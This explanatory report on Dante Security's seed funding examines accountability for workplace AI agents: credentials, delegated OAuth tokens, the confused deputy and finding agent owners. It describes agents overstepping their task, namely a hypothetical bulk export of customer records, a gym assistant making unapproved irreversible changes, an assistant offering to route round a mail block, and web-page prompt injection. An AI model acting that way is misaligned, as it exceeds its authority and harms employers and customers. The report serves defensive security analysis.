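# Dante Security's $10 million launch and accountability for workplace AI agents

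## What did Dante Security launch, and who is behind it?

Dante Security is a cybersecurity startup in Tel Aviv and New York that makes software to track AI agents inside companies. An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as reading files or sending messages, to complete a task. On 24 November 2026, Dante announced that it had raised $10 million in a seed round, a young company's first sizeable sale of shares to outside investors. The venture capital firm NFX led the round, and Alpha Drive, Inovia and other private investors joined it (Dina, 2026, *Dante Security exits stealth with $10M to make AI agents accountable*; Orbach, 2026, *Former Imperva executives raise $10 million Seed to secure AI agents*). Until then, Dante had operated in stealth, without publicly describing its product.

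The company is less than a year old. It told Dina that its first paying customers were already coming on board, which doesn't establish how many there are or whether any of them yet uses the software across a whole business. The two news reports are also less independent than they look. Both went online at 13:00 GMT on the same day, which suggests that Dante briefed journalists in advance and set the publication time. Dina is also the CRO (usually short for chief revenue officer, a commercial job) of The Next Web, the site that ran the story. There is little reason to doubt the size of the round or the names of the investors where the two reports agree, but their claims about how well the product works come from the company.

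### AI agents, tool calls and credentials

An AI agent carries out tasks itself, whereas a chatbot answers questions and leaves a person to act on the answers. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes agents as systems that interpret plain-language instructions and coordinate actions across different tools and data sources. It lists customer support, document summaries and complicated scheduling as typical uses.

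Suppose a sales manager has a meeting on Thursday with a customer whose contract is about to expire. She gives an agent one instruction, to summarise the company's dealings with the customer since March and send the summary to the two colleagues who will be there. The agent's language model produces only text, so it cannot open a mailbox. The software around the model therefore supplies her instruction along with a list of available tools and the format for requesting each one. The model first outputs a structured request to search the mailbox for messages from the customer since March. The software runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. The model then requests the customer's record from the sales database, followed by the contract from the shared drive. Finally, it drafts the summary and outputs a request for the mail system to send it.

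Each of those requests is a tool call, which is a request from an agent to an outside system. The manager stated only a goal, and the model worked out the four calls itself. Tool calls are also a practical way to tell agents from chatbots. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes a security product that looks for tool use in traffic to separate agent sessions from ordinary chat sessions.

The first three calls only read information, but the fourth changes something outside the agent, which matters for security. The manager can throw away a poor summary drafted by a chatbot, but if an agent mistakenly sends the customer a summary containing the company's private pricing notes, the customer has it before the manager knows anything went wrong.

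Each of the four systems would require a credential, which is a password, key or token that the system accepts as proof of who is asking. People mostly log in with passwords, while programs more often use API keys or tokens. An API key is a long string of characters that a service issues to identify the program or account making a request. A service issues a token after somebody has approved the access, and the token may expire or cover only certain actions. For example, the manager might click a button that lets the agent read and send mail from her account, and the mail service would then give the agent a token for that purpose without revealing her password.

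An agent that works across many systems collects many credentials. Krebs on Security (2026) reports on agents whose configuration files held every credential they used, including API keys, tokens for chat bots and signing keys, which programs use to prove who a message or piece of software came from. O'Reilly, a researcher quoted there, found hundreds of servers running such agents exposed on the internet. He said that anyone who read one of those files could impersonate the agent's operator to the operator's contacts.

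Companies accept this because an agent without access is not much use. In the example, the customer's history with the company is in email, the value of the account is in the sales database and the terms are in the contract. If the manager had to find all three and paste them into a chat window, she would have done most of the work herself. Similarly, a programming agent that cannot open a company's code or run its tests can offer suggestions, but it cannot fix a fault and check the repair. Orbach writes that as firms hand more tasks to agents, they also give them access to critical systems and sensitive data, and permission to act on employees' behalf.

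The agents' jobs are mostly routine. Palo Alto Networks' *Securing AI Agents* (2025) mentions updating customer records, generating reports, moving files between systems and setting up cloud computing resources. It also cites a 2025 survey by the consultancy PwC in which 79% of companies had already deployed agents. That figure probably includes everything from small trials to daily use, and Palo Alto Networks sells products to protect agents, so the figure suggests that agents were common in business by late 2025 but doesn't measure how much work they did.

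Auth0, which sells login software, illustrates the risk of all this access with a company that keeps its sales data in one service and its payroll in another. A thief who steals a salesperson's credential cannot reach the payroll, because the two services are separate. If one agent has access to both, that separation is gone. Auth0 has an interest in emphasizing the danger, but the argument doesn't depend on trusting the company. The agent is valuable because it can combine information from several places, but that same access means one mistake or theft can affect all of them.

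### What the product is said to do

Dina says Dante's software first finds the agents running across a company's systems, including unregistered ones that employees have set up without approval from the security team or whoever controls spending. For each agent, the software then traces what someone told it to do, what it did, and which systems and data it touched. It also gives each agent a named owner, whom the company holds answerable for it. Employees and executives can see their own agents, while the security team can see all of them and sets the rules. Dante says it has tried this out in its own experiment, in which faked web pages led agents from four AI developers into tasks they would normally refuse.

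In the sales manager's case, such a system would ideally show that the agent exists and that she owns it, along with her request, the four tool calls in order, and the addresses the summary went to. If the summary had gone to the customer, the security team would know whom to call. This example illustrates Dante's stated aim, but it has published no sample record from a real company.

"Security has spent decades deciding who gets the keys," Moshe Lipsker, Dante's chief executive, told Dina, referring to the traditional work of controlling access to credentials. Dante wants to sell companies a way to know what an AI agent did with its credentials once it had them. Lipsker argues that this accountability makes it safe for large companies to use AI widely.

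### The founders and the investors

Lipsker founded the company with Gabi Beyo and Shai Feinberg. He and Beyo came from Imperva, a security firm that protects databases and web applications. According to Cybertech Israel's *Moshe Lipsker*, Lipsker joined Imperva in 2018 as vice president of engineering for data security, after running research and development at Cellebrite, which makes tools for extracting data from phones, and holding executive posts at the conferencing company Polycom. He rose to general manager of Imperva's Israeli operations and its global head of research and development.

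Thales, the French defence and technology group, bought Imperva in 2023 for about $3.6 billion, as Kogosowski (2024) recounts in *Cybertech Global TLV*. Dina's report says Lipsker ran Imperva's Israeli business until Imperva became part of Thales. He stayed after the sale for the roughly two years it took to merge the companies. CTech's *Imperva Israel GM exits as Thales finalizes cyber merger* reported on 2 November 2025 that he stepped down when Thales split his job between two people. In his farewell post, he listed rebuilding Imperva's data security business and helping to bring about the sale among his main achievements.

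Dante was less than a year old on 24 November 2026, so it did not yet exist when CTech reported Lipsker's departure a year and three weeks earlier. The founders moved quickly, going from forming the company to a working product, a funding round and the first sales in under twelve months. No customer can have used the software for long.

Lipsker's earlier public warnings about AI concerned outsiders using it to attack companies. In an April 2024 conference talk, which Kogosowski summarised, he put generative AI first among six security trends because it made attacks easier for people with little skill. He made the same case in a September 2024 column, which CTech's *Moshe Lipsker* page lists as "How GenAI lowers barriers to hacking for everyone". Dante's product instead deals with agents that a company's own staff have switched on, usually for good reasons.

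Beyo was a development manager in Imperva's innovation department, Orbach reports. Patent Leaderboard's *Gabriel Beyo* lists two patents that Imperva obtained in 2023, one on policy control in databases and the other on the enrichment of database logs. The inventor is probably Dante's co-founder, though the listing has no biography to confirm it. If so, his patents address a problem close to Dante's. Business applications often log in to a database through one shared account, so the database's log shows the application and not the employee who used it. Security staff then have to add information from elsewhere to learn who looked at what. An agent acting through an employee's account creates a related problem, since the log shows the employee and not the agent. People who had worked on the first problem might naturally take up the second, although neither Dina nor Orbach reports that Dante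 began that way.

Feinberg is a serial entrepreneur, though Dina doesn't name his earlier companies. He and Lipsker met in the reconnaissance unit of Israel's Golani infantry brigade, according to Orbach, and Lipsker is now a colonel in the reserves. The founders' records are good evidence that they can build security software and sell it to large organisations, but weaker evidence that they can do this for AI agents, which offices hardly used for most of Lipsker's time at Imperva.

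NFX had invested in security companies before, including Koi Security, Vendict and Veriti, and its website has essays explaining why. Koi helps companies control the software their employees install. In the essay on Koi, NFX general partner Gigi Levy-Weiss wrote that knowing about risks is not enough, and praised Koi because its customers could enforce their policies and automatically block dangerous software. That argument bears on Dante because Dina's account of it is mostly about knowing which agents exist, what they did and who answers for them. Security teams set rules, but Dina does not explain what happens when an agent is about to break one.

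Seed investors have little revenue to examine, so they bet largely on the founders and the size of the market. The $10 million is a sign that experienced investors expect companies to pay for control over their agents, but it is not evidence that the software works. The same is true of the $35 million that Mint Security, a rival, announced a week later, which Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mint Security raises $35M to stop AI agents going off script*.

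### What is undisclosed

Dina gives no valuation for Dante, so it is unclear what share of the company the investors received for their $10 million. The report also omits customer names, the number of customers and prices. "First paying customers" could describe a large bank that had used the software for months or a handful of small firms on trial contracts, and the bank would be better evidence.

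The technical gaps are wider. Dina does not say whether the software runs on employees' computers, inspects network traffic or collects records from the services that agents use. That choice affects which agents it can find. Dina also does not list the agents and business systems it supports, or explain how Dante picks an owner when one person built an agent, another uses it and a third pays for it. Nor does Dina say whether the software can stop a tool call before it takes effect. That would matter to the sales manager, because a record of the misdirected email would reach her after the customer had read it.

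Dina cites no outside test either. Dante, which sells the product, designed the only experiment in the report and announced the result.

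## Why can a risky action by an AI agent look approved?

According to Dina, Dante argues that agents log in as real employees, so a risky action by an agent looks like an employee using access they already have, and existing security tools let it through. Dante uses this argument to sell its product, but government agencies describe much the same problem. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with counterparts in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, warns that when an attacker misuses a trusted agent, the audit logs "appear legitimate" and the company takes longer to notice.

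### A supplier check that ends in an export

Maya, a hypothetical employee, works in purchasing at a company that makes commercial ovens. The company has bought a few thermostats from a small supplier, and Maya is considering a much larger order. She asks an agent to find out whether the supplier is reliable and write her a page on what it finds.

The agent uses Maya's login, which gives it access to the company's purchasing files and customer database. Maya needs the database a few times a year, to find out which customers have a faulty part. The agent reads the supplier's website and looks through past orders. Then it exports all 4,200 customer records, including names, addresses and phone numbers, from the database to a file. Maya gets her page about the supplier but doesn't know about the export.

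The database adds a line like this to its log:

```
2026-11-12 14:07:32  user=maya  action=export  table=customers  rows=4200  result=allowed
```

An investigator who reads that line a week later learns which account exported the records, how many and when, and that the database permitted it. All of this is accurate, but she cannot tell whether Maya clicked the export button or an agent made the request. Nor can she tell which agent it might have been, what Maya had asked it to do, or what it had read just before. Adding the computer's network address to the log might not help, because an agent running on Maya's laptop connects from the same address as Maya. The investigator would need a record of the agent's own steps, which the database doesn't keep. Without one, she can ask Maya, who will truthfully say that she exported nothing, but a guilty employee would say the same.

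In security, non-repudiation means having evidence strong enough that a person cannot plausibly deny having done something. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that agents running commands under a user's account undermine non-repudiation. Without it, neither the company nor Maya can prove whether she took the records.

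Dante's claim that existing tools let such actions pass is too sweeping, however. A tool that only checks permissions would allow the export, but many companies also have tools that look for unusual behaviour. One of those might well notice that Maya, who normally looks up a dozen customers at a time, has exported 4,200. The Australian Signals Directorate points out that the makers of such tools tune them to recognise normal behaviour, so an intruder using a trusted agent's identity can escape notice until something clearly abnormal happens. An agent that copied fifteen records a day would be much harder to catch. Dante's claim is therefore most convincing for actions that resemble ordinary work. Even when a tool raises an alarm, the investigator starts from the same log line.

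### How agents come to hold an employee's login

The simplest way for an agent to get an employee's credentials is for the employee to hand them over. NIST reports that giving agents personal and work credentials has quickly become common. Its post draws on public comments and on conversations with companies and other organisations, so it has no figure for how common. People do this because typing in a password takes seconds, whereas getting the IT department to set up a separate account for an agent might take days.

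An employee can also run the agent on her own computer under her own user account, which many programmers prefer, according to NIST. The agent can then impersonate her and access everything her account can. This setup also makes it hard for the company to keep a central list of its agents.

A third route is to put an API key or a long-lived token in the agent's settings. Most such tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them, so a service can't tell the intended agent from a thief who has copied its token. NIST recommends tokens that expire quickly and work with only one service. It also recommends Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which requires a program to prove that it holds a secret key matching the token. These measures make stolen tokens less useful, but they wouldn't have prevented Maya's export, because she gave the agent her access herself.

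### Authentication and authorization

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines whether to permit it. In Maya's case, the database authenticated the request by accepting her login. It then authorized the export because purchasing staff may export customer records. Both checks worked as the company had set them up. However, the database could not determine whether researching the thermostat supplier required exporting all the customer records, because the request didn't mention the supplier.

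Companies have long tolerated this gap because employees use their own judgement to fill it. Maya's employer gives her more access than any single task requires, because resetting her permissions every day would be impractical, and relies on her to use it sensibly. She knows without being told that a question about thermostats is no reason to download every customer's phone number, and that she could lose her job for doing so. An agent using her login gets the same access, but the company has much less reason to rely on its judgement.

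An agent can overstep even when no attacker is involved. *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (Technology Decisions, August 2026) described an AI assistant that changed an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules permitted. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. The user had asked for a booking but had not approved either change. The harm was small, but an agent with access to a company's payments or customer files could take a similar shortcut.

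The timing of the authorization check also matters. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a customer support agent whose permissions the company checks only at startup. An attacker later takes over a scheduling tool connected to the agent. The agent still relies on the startup check and uses account-management functions that should have required a new check for each request. The attacker then moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

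Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, argue that language models are unreliable judges of their own authority, even when nobody is trying to trick them. They therefore propose that separate software accept or refuse every tool call the model proposes. This would close the gap in the customer support example. It would do less for Maya, because her account was still entitled to export records at 14:07. A fresh check helps only if the software can compare the request with something narrower than her general permissions.

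### The confused deputy

The underlying problem long predates AI agents. Norm Hardy, a programmer, named it in a 1988 paper, *The Confused Deputy*. His example was a compiler, a program that turns source code into software a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to a system folder that held its usage statistics and also the billing records. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote it. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it had no way to separate the user's permissions from its own.

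A confused deputy is an intermediary that uses its authority for a person or purpose that the authority was never meant to serve. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a modern example. A company lets an agent that installs security patches change files on every computer. Someone outside the IT department asks the agent to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, which record traffic into and out of the network. The agent does both, deleting logs that the person could not have deleted themselves.

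Maya's case is slightly different. She does have permission to export customer records, but she didn't intend to use it here. The export could have happened in at least two ways. Text on the supplier's website may have instructed the agent to fetch the records, in which case whoever wrote the text used Maya's authority, as Hardy's user used the compiler's. Or the agent may have reasoned that customers' complaints about the thermostats would be useful evidence, and exported the whole table when it needed only a few rows. Only the first is strictly a confused deputy, because in the second nobody without permission asked for anything. The log line would be the same in both cases, but the company would want to respond very differently.

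Hardy's remedy was to require users to pass permissions along with their requests. A user who wanted output in a certain file would have to give the compiler both the file's name and permission to write to it, which a user without that permission couldn't do. This is harder with an agent because the user may not specify which files to use. Maya asked for a page about a supplier and left the agent to work out which files to open.

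### Five layers of authority

More people and programs stand between Maya and the database than the log line shows. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources on agents and access control, and they arrange these people and programs in a "principal hierarchy". A principal is anyone or anything whose identity, authority or accountability matters to a tool call. The table applies their five layers to Maya's request, assuming her agent passes part of the work to a second agent.

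| Layer | Principal | In Maya's case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human user | Maya, who asks for the research |
| 1 | Operator | Her employer, which configures the agent, chooses its tools and sets its rules |
| 2 | Orchestrator agent | The agent that interprets her request and plans the work |
| 3 | Sub-agent | A helper that the orchestrator starts in order to look for complaints about the thermostats |
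| 4 | Tool endpoint | The supplier's website, the purchasing files and the customer database |

Authority should start with Maya and get narrower at each step down. Her employer can forbid things she asks for. The orchestrator should receive only the authority the research requires, and the helper only what it needs to find complaints. Surapani and colleagues call this narrowing attenuation. For instance, an agent summarising documents doesn't need to change them, so any helper it starts should have read-only access.

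In practice, authority often doesn't narrow as a request is passed on, and the reasons for the request get lost. The orchestrator might shorten Maya's request to "find complaints about the thermostats", without telling the helper that she wanted a one-page summary for a purchasing decision. The helper may then call the database with a credential that identifies the software it runs on but not Maya. The database can confirm that the credential is real, but it can't connect the export to what Maya wanted. A log of that call would be even less useful than the one with her name in it.

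The supplier's website is in the bottom layer and should have no authority over anyone, but its text goes straight into the orchestrator's input, where it can influence what happens next. Surapani and colleagues therefore keep two maps, one of who gave authority to whom and one of where information came from and where it may go, and want software to check both before each tool call. On the map of authority, Maya's export looks fine, because she may export records and the agent was working for her. The map of information might show that the idea of exporting them came from the supplier's website, which would be a good reason to refuse, since the supplier has no legitimate reason to ask for the company's customer list.

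The five layers simplify real systems, where agents can also pass work sideways to other agents and several lines of delegation can merge. Building the hierarchy into software wouldn't make the decisions easy, either. But the layers show why "who did this?" can have several correct answers, and why a log that records only one name will omit most of them.

### Tokens that name both Maya and the agent

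The standard technical remedy is to put the agent's name next to Maya's. It builds on OAuth, a widely used standard for giving programs limited access to a person's account. The program receives a token from an authorization server, which is the system that decides who gets access to what. In the common format, the token is a short list of statements, known as claims, with the server's digital signature to show that nobody has altered them. A simplified token naming only Maya would contain the following:

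```
{
  "sub": "maya",
  "aud": "customer-database",
  "scope": "customers.read customers.export"
}
```

In this token, "sub" (subject) identifies the person whose access is being used, "aud" (audience) identifies the service that should accept the token, and "scope" lists the permitted actions. A real token would also include an expiry time and the name of the server that issued it. If the agent presents this token, the database can't distinguish the agent's request from one Maya made herself. RFC 8693, the 2020 internet standard for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, calls this impersonation.

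The same standard also provides for delegation, in which the agent keeps an identity of its own. The agent sends the authorization server two tokens, one representing Maya and one representing itself. The server checks them, decides whether this agent may act for Maya, and issues a new token with an "act" claim, short for actor:

```
{
  "sub": "maya",
  "act": { "sub": "research-agent" },
  "aud": "customer-database",
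  "scope": "customers.read customers.export"
}
```

The database can now log that the research agent exported 4,200 records on Maya's behalf. If the agent passes work to a helper, the server can nest one "act" claim inside another, with the helper on the outside as the current actor and the research agent inside as the earlier one. Under RFC 8693, services should base their decisions on the subject and the current actor and treat earlier actors as information only, so the longer chain is more useful for a later investigation than for the database's decision at the time.

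This solves several of the problems in Maya's case. The investigator knows that an agent made the request, and Maya has evidence that she didn't make it by hand. The company can set different rules for each, such as letting Maya export records but letting an agent acting for her only read them. If the agent misbehaves, the company can cut off its access without interrupting Maya's work.

None of this works unless the agent has its own identity. NIST wants companies to give agents their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system operating them. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, goes further in *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026). It proposes a short-lived identity linked to evidence such as a signature of the agent's current code and model, with a new check at every critical operation. This evidence is useful because a name like "research-agent"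 is only a label, and somebody could replace the model behind it without changing the label in the log.

The services that receive these tokens also have to log the "act" claim. If the customer database ignores it and logs only the subject, the investigator is left with the original line. If Maya typed her password into the agent, no tokens are exchanged at all. Dina's report doesn't mention whether Dante's software issues delegated tokens, reads those that other systems issue, or works out from other evidence that an agent was involved. Using other evidence would be the most useful approach for a company whose employees already share their logins, though probably the least certain.

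Even a perfect delegated token doesn't establish whether an action fits the task the agent was given. The second token above permits the export, as the first does, and doesn't mention thermostats. Surapani and colleagues note that an ordinary OAuth scope such as "files.read" doesn't specify the purpose of the task, which documents are relevant, who may receive them, or that access should end when the task does. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate, a purchasing agent has broad access to a company's finances, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over a minor tool connected to the agent can change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alarm. The logs name the correct agent and look legitimate because the nature of the actions is normal for that trusted agent.

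One response is to make permissions more specific. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a program request detailed permissions instead of a broad scope. Surapani and colleagues describe the ideal as an "authorization envelope", which would specify the permitted operations, files, recipients and time window for a task, and how far an agent may delegate the work. Maya's envelope might let the agent read the supplier's order history and any complaints about its thermostats, report only to her, and use one helper until five o'clock. A request to export the whole customer table would fail.

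But somebody has to write the envelope. Maya typed one sentence and probably couldn't list the files a good answer requires. A language model could draft the envelope from her sentence, but it might misread her, which is the mistake the envelope is meant to guard against. The agent could instead ask her before opening each new source, but NIST warns that people who get too many such requests start clicking "allow" without reading them. Attackers already exploit this habit by flooding people with login prompts until they approve one. Surapani and colleagues add that no widely adopted vocabulary expresses the purpose a person has approved in a form a database could enforce.

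Even a good envelope would not prevent every error. An agent allowed to read complaints could copy customers' home addresses into Maya's summary without breaking any rule. Somebody would have to compare the agent's actions with Maya's request to decide whether that served the task, and no token contains her request.

### The NIST project on agent identity

NIST has begun work on common guidance for these problems through its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues) proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. Access systems would distinguish agents from people. Companies would link each agent to the identity of the user it acts for and log its actions under the agent's own identity.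 The project would also track the prompts and data an agent receives, so that companies could consider them when deciding what to permit. The centre would publish a practice guide based on systems built in its laboratories.

The proposal covers agents that a company runs itself for office work, security or software development, but not agents from untrusted outside sources. It would cover Maya's agent if her employer had set it up.

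Much of the paper consists of questions. Booth and colleagues ask how an agent might convey the intent of its actions, and how a company can limit an agent to the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do. They also ask how to link an agent's actions to a person's authorization firmly enough that neither can be denied later. NIST therefore regarded these questions as open in February, and they are close to the ones a delegated token leaves unanswered in Maya's case.

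The comment period ran from 5 February to 2 April. The short proposal drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the notice for a conference talk by one of the paper's authors. Respondents included companies that sell identity software. SpruceID (2026) wanted every agent to have a unique identifier, and companies to tie both identity and permissions to the environment in which the agent runs. In *NIST and AI agents*, DePriest, Wang and Malnick (2026) gave the view of the password manager company 1Password that agent identity is a set of separate challenges with no single solution.

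In an August blog post that drew on these comments, NIST reported that companies and identity vendors agree that agents should have their own identities. It argued that most of the dangers are old ones that existing standards can reduce. For tasks that pass through several agents, NIST pointed to Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development. The tokens would carry the details of an authorization along the chain and help narrow that authorization at each step. Agents that consumers run for themselves are harder to handle, because a business receiving a request may be unable to tell whether it came from the agent or its user.

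Progress since then has been piecemeal. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. A second blog post, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), followed on 27 October. But in mid-November, the project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed the status as "Soliciting Comments" (the page now uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the concept paper used "AI"). The centre had released a summary of the comments and was accepting more on a rolling basis. Galluzzo likewise referred to the demonstration as one that was planned. A company considering Dante's software at its launch could therefore ask whether it works with established standards such as OAuth, but had no finished NIST practice guide for agents to judge it by.

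## How can a company find its agents and name an owner for each?

A company cannot give an agent its own identity, as NIST recommends, until it knows the agent exists. In a 2026 survey, 82% of enterprises had discovered unknown agents within the past year, and 68% were highly confident in their ability to see their agents, according to TechIntelPro's *Cloud Security Alliance Survey*, so at least half reported both. Some may have been confident because they had just found the missing agents, but they could hardly know how many they had still missed. The unknown agents turned up most often in internal automation and scripts (51%) and on language-model platforms (47%).

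Dante's software looks for agents that lack security or spending approval, but neither Dina nor Chaturvedi (2026), in *Dante Security Raises $10 Million in Seed Funding Led by NFX*, says which records the software searches. A company can look for agents in its login system, on employees' laptops, in its network traffic, in the business software it rents and in its expense records. Suppose Maya's employer, the oven maker, searches all of these after discovering that its customer records were exported.

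### Where agents leave evidence

The login system is the quickest place to start. When an employee clicks "allow" to connect an agent to her work mailbox, the system records who approved the connection and when, which application received access, and what it may do. An administrator can list these grants in an afternoon and cancel any that look dangerous. The approver's name also helps later in finding an owner.

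But Maya gave the agent her own login, so the system records no grant, only sign-ins that look like hers. API keys can also bypass the login system, because the sales database or the mail service may issue them directly. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) found that 44% of organisations used or planned to use long-lived API keys for agents, and 43% usernames and passwords. The login system doesn't cover employees' private accounts either. The Hacker News' *Radio With No Radar* (2026) describes an employee who asked an AI assistant to start a mass mailing. The company's system blocked it because there were too many recipients, so the assistant offered to send the messages from the employee's personal mailbox, which it could also use. The employee agreed without realising that this bypassed the approved system. A search of the company's own grants would probably have missed the connection to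 that mailbox.

A grant can also belong to an application that isn't an agent. A calendar add-on and an agent may request the same permissions, so someone has to find out which applications contain a model that chooses its own actions.

Management software can list a laptop's installed programs, its browser and code editor extensions, and whatever is running. SiliconANGLE reported that WitnessAI, a security startup, looks for the desktop version of Claude, ChatGPT with plugins, AI extensions in the code editor VS Code, and agents that employees have built with toolkits such as LangChain and CrewAI. A vendor doesn't always have to install its own scanner. Dash, another startup, takes laptop records from the security company CrowdStrike, according to SiliconANGLE.

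This would probably find Maya's agent if she ran it on her work laptop, but not if she ran it on her home computer or a rented server. A short script that calls a language model is also hard to tell from the hundreds of ordinary scripts on a programmer's machine, which may be one reason agents so often go unnoticed in scripts. And finding a program that can act as an agent doesn't show that anyone uses it that way, since Maya's colleague may have installed the same program and only asked it to correct his spelling. The program's settings file would help because it lists the connected tools, but such files can also contain credentials, so the company would have to protect the scanner that reads them.

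A company can look for agents in its network traffic. An agent that uses an outside provider's model has to contact that provider each time the model chooses a step. It may also contact tool servers, which offer functions such as searching a database, often through a common format called the Model Context Protocol. If the oven maker sends its traffic through a gateway, a checkpoint that inspects connections, it can see which computer contacted which provider or tool server, and when. But most of this traffic is encrypted. Without decrypting it, the company sees little more than the address, which may be the same for a chatbot session and an agent session. WitnessAI's method of telling the two apart by their tool calls requires access to the contents.

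The gateway misses an agent whose model runs on the laptop, at least until the agent contacts another service. It also misses agents inside software the company rents, because they work entirely on the vendor's computers. According to The Hacker News, an agent in Salesforce that reads customer records and adds notes to support cases sends nothing through the customer's gateway, and neither do agents inside Slack, Microsoft 365 and Workday. The Hacker News also claims, without giving figures, that the agents companies host themselves are the smallest and slowest-growing group.

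A gateway is itself a risk because so much passes through it. In March 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM, an open-source gateway for requests to language models. Malicious versions were available for about forty minutes, and the security firm CloudSEK later estimated that they had exposed more than 2,500 organisations.

The best evidence of agents inside rented software is the vendor's own list, which may include each agent's creator, permissions and last use. Microsoft is combining its lists in a product called Agent 365, which it describes as one place to find and manage all agents. Microsoft's identity system can also cover agents built on Amazon's Bedrock service or the automation tool n8n, but only after someone sets up the connection. A company that rents software from four vendors may have four lists, each with different information. An agent that an employee built elsewhere and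 connected with an API key may appear on none of them.

Expense records can reveal some agents that leave no trace on the company's systems. If Maya paid $20 a month for her agent and claimed the money back, the finance department has her name, the seller and the date, even if she used the agent only at home. But free agents don't produce a bill, and agents included in software the company already pays for don't produce a separate one. An invoice from a model provider might cover one agent or fifty. A $20 subscription could also be for a plain chatbot, and the claim may arrive weeks after the employee started using the agent. Dina's mention of spending approval suggests that expense records might be useful to Dante, but it isn't evidence that Dante's software reads them.

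The records are more useful when combined. The program on Maya's laptop, its traffic at 14:07 and the monthly subscription would each be weak evidence, but together they make it likely that an agent was running when the export happened. Whoever combines them has to recognise that all three refer to the same agent, or the company will count it three times. All five searches could still miss a free agent that uses a copied password on a home computer. A company considering Dante could test for these gaps by setting up a few agents of different kinds, without telling Dante where they are, and checking which ones the software finds.

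### From a clue to an owner

Dina's report doesn't describe how Dante chooses owners. The obvious method is to infer a likely owner from the evidence, ask that person to confirm, record what they agree to do, and transfer the responsibility to someone else when their job changes.

The account an agent uses is usually the best clue to its owner. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for security chiefs, says an employee who runs a personal agent on a laptop is accountable for the result, just as they are for anything else done with their credentials. It adds that accountability becomes ambiguous when an agent uses someone's identity in systems that person isn't watching. An account shared by several agents or people is a much poorer clue. Security Point Break's *AI Agent Overload* (2026) reports on a Cloud Security Alliance survey, paid for by the identity company Aembit, in which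 43% of organisations relied on shared or generic service accounts for agents. A service account belongs to a program instead of a person, so its name might be something like "reports-2".

If the account doesn't help, the company can look for the agent's creator or the person it issued the device to, but either may be the wrong owner. Suppose a contractor built an agent that sorts the oven maker's warranty claims and runs on a server in the IT department. The contractor has left and the IT department only keeps the server running, but the warranty team reads the results every morning. The head of that team is probably the right owner, although her name is on neither the agent nor the server. The finance department might find her by checking whose budget pays for the agent.

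The software should therefore treat its first answer as a guess. Its message to Maya should describe the agent, list the systems it can use and explain what owning it involves. She should be able to reply that it isn't hers, or that somebody else now uses it. If she never replies, the company could ask her manager or suspend the agent. Suspension is reasonable for a research assistant but could do real damage if the agent pays suppliers. If the company takes the easier option of treating silence as consent, Maya may not learn that she owns an agent until the security team calls about it.

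The company then has to write the arrangement down. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends a registry that covers each agent's owner, where it runs, what it may access and how it logs in. OpenAI similarly advises companies to distinguish the responsible user or organisation from the agent, the software running it and the task. An entry for Maya's agent might look like this:

```
agent:          supplier-research
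runs on:        Maya's work laptop
owner:          Maya, purchasing (confirmed 2026-11-20)
purpose:        research on suppliers
access:         purchasing files; customer database, including export
logs in with:   Maya's own login
confirm again:  2027-02-20
successor:      head of purchasing
```

Writing the entry exposes two problems. The agent is meant to research suppliers but has permission to export customer data, and it logs in as Maya instead of with a token that names them both. Maya is well placed to notice that the access doesn't fit the purpose, so having an owner is useful even if nothing goes wrong. Being the owner doesn't necessarily mean she would deserve the blame for a mistake.

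The entry goes out of date when Maya changes jobs. If she leaves the company, the closure of her account can trigger a search for a new owner. If she moves to marketing, her account stays open and the agent may keep running, although she no longer knows which suppliers the company is considering. The registry therefore needs to receive notice of job changes from the personnel system, as well as notice of account closures.

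### Who sees what in Dante's product

The security team sees every agent in Dante's product, but letting employees see their own could help correct mistakes, since Maya would notice an unfamiliar agent under her name sooner than a security analyst would. Executives also see "their own agents", but it's unclear from Dina's report whether that means the agents they use themselves or all those in their departments. The difference matters to the head of purchasing, who is the successor for Maya's agent and would want to see it before taking it over.

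Chaturvedi adds that Dante alerts the responsible employees when an agent approaches the limits of a policy, so that they can review sensitive actions. Dina doesn't mention this feature. Chaturvedi gives no example and doesn't explain whether the agent has to wait until they respond, so the claim needs confirmation from Dante's documentation or a demonstration.

The alerts' usefulness would depend on how many records an agent requests at once and who receives the alerts. Suppose the oven maker allows agents to export up to 500 customer records a day and warns the owner at 400. If Maya's agent exported 50 records at a time, she would get an alert after the eighth batch and could stop it. If it requested all 4,200 at once, the software would have no chance to warn her first, and only blocking the request itself would help. An alert sent only to the owner also wouldn't help if the owner were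 stealing the data.

### Microsoft's sponsors

Microsoft has published a much fuller description of how it assigns responsibility. Its Entra Agent ID gives agents identities within Entra, the login and access system that many companies already use for their staff. The product divides responsibility among three roles, summarised in the table from Microsoft's documentation. Dante's owner is closest to Microsoft's "sponsor", because Microsoft uses "owner" for a technical administrator.

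| Role in Entra | Who usually holds it | Required? | Main powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | A developer or IT specialist | No | Change settings and credentials; disable, restore or permanently delete the agent's identity |
| Sponsor | A team leader, product manager or other business user | Yes, when somebody creates an agent identity | Request access for the agent; disable its identity or delete it recoverably; change its sponsors |
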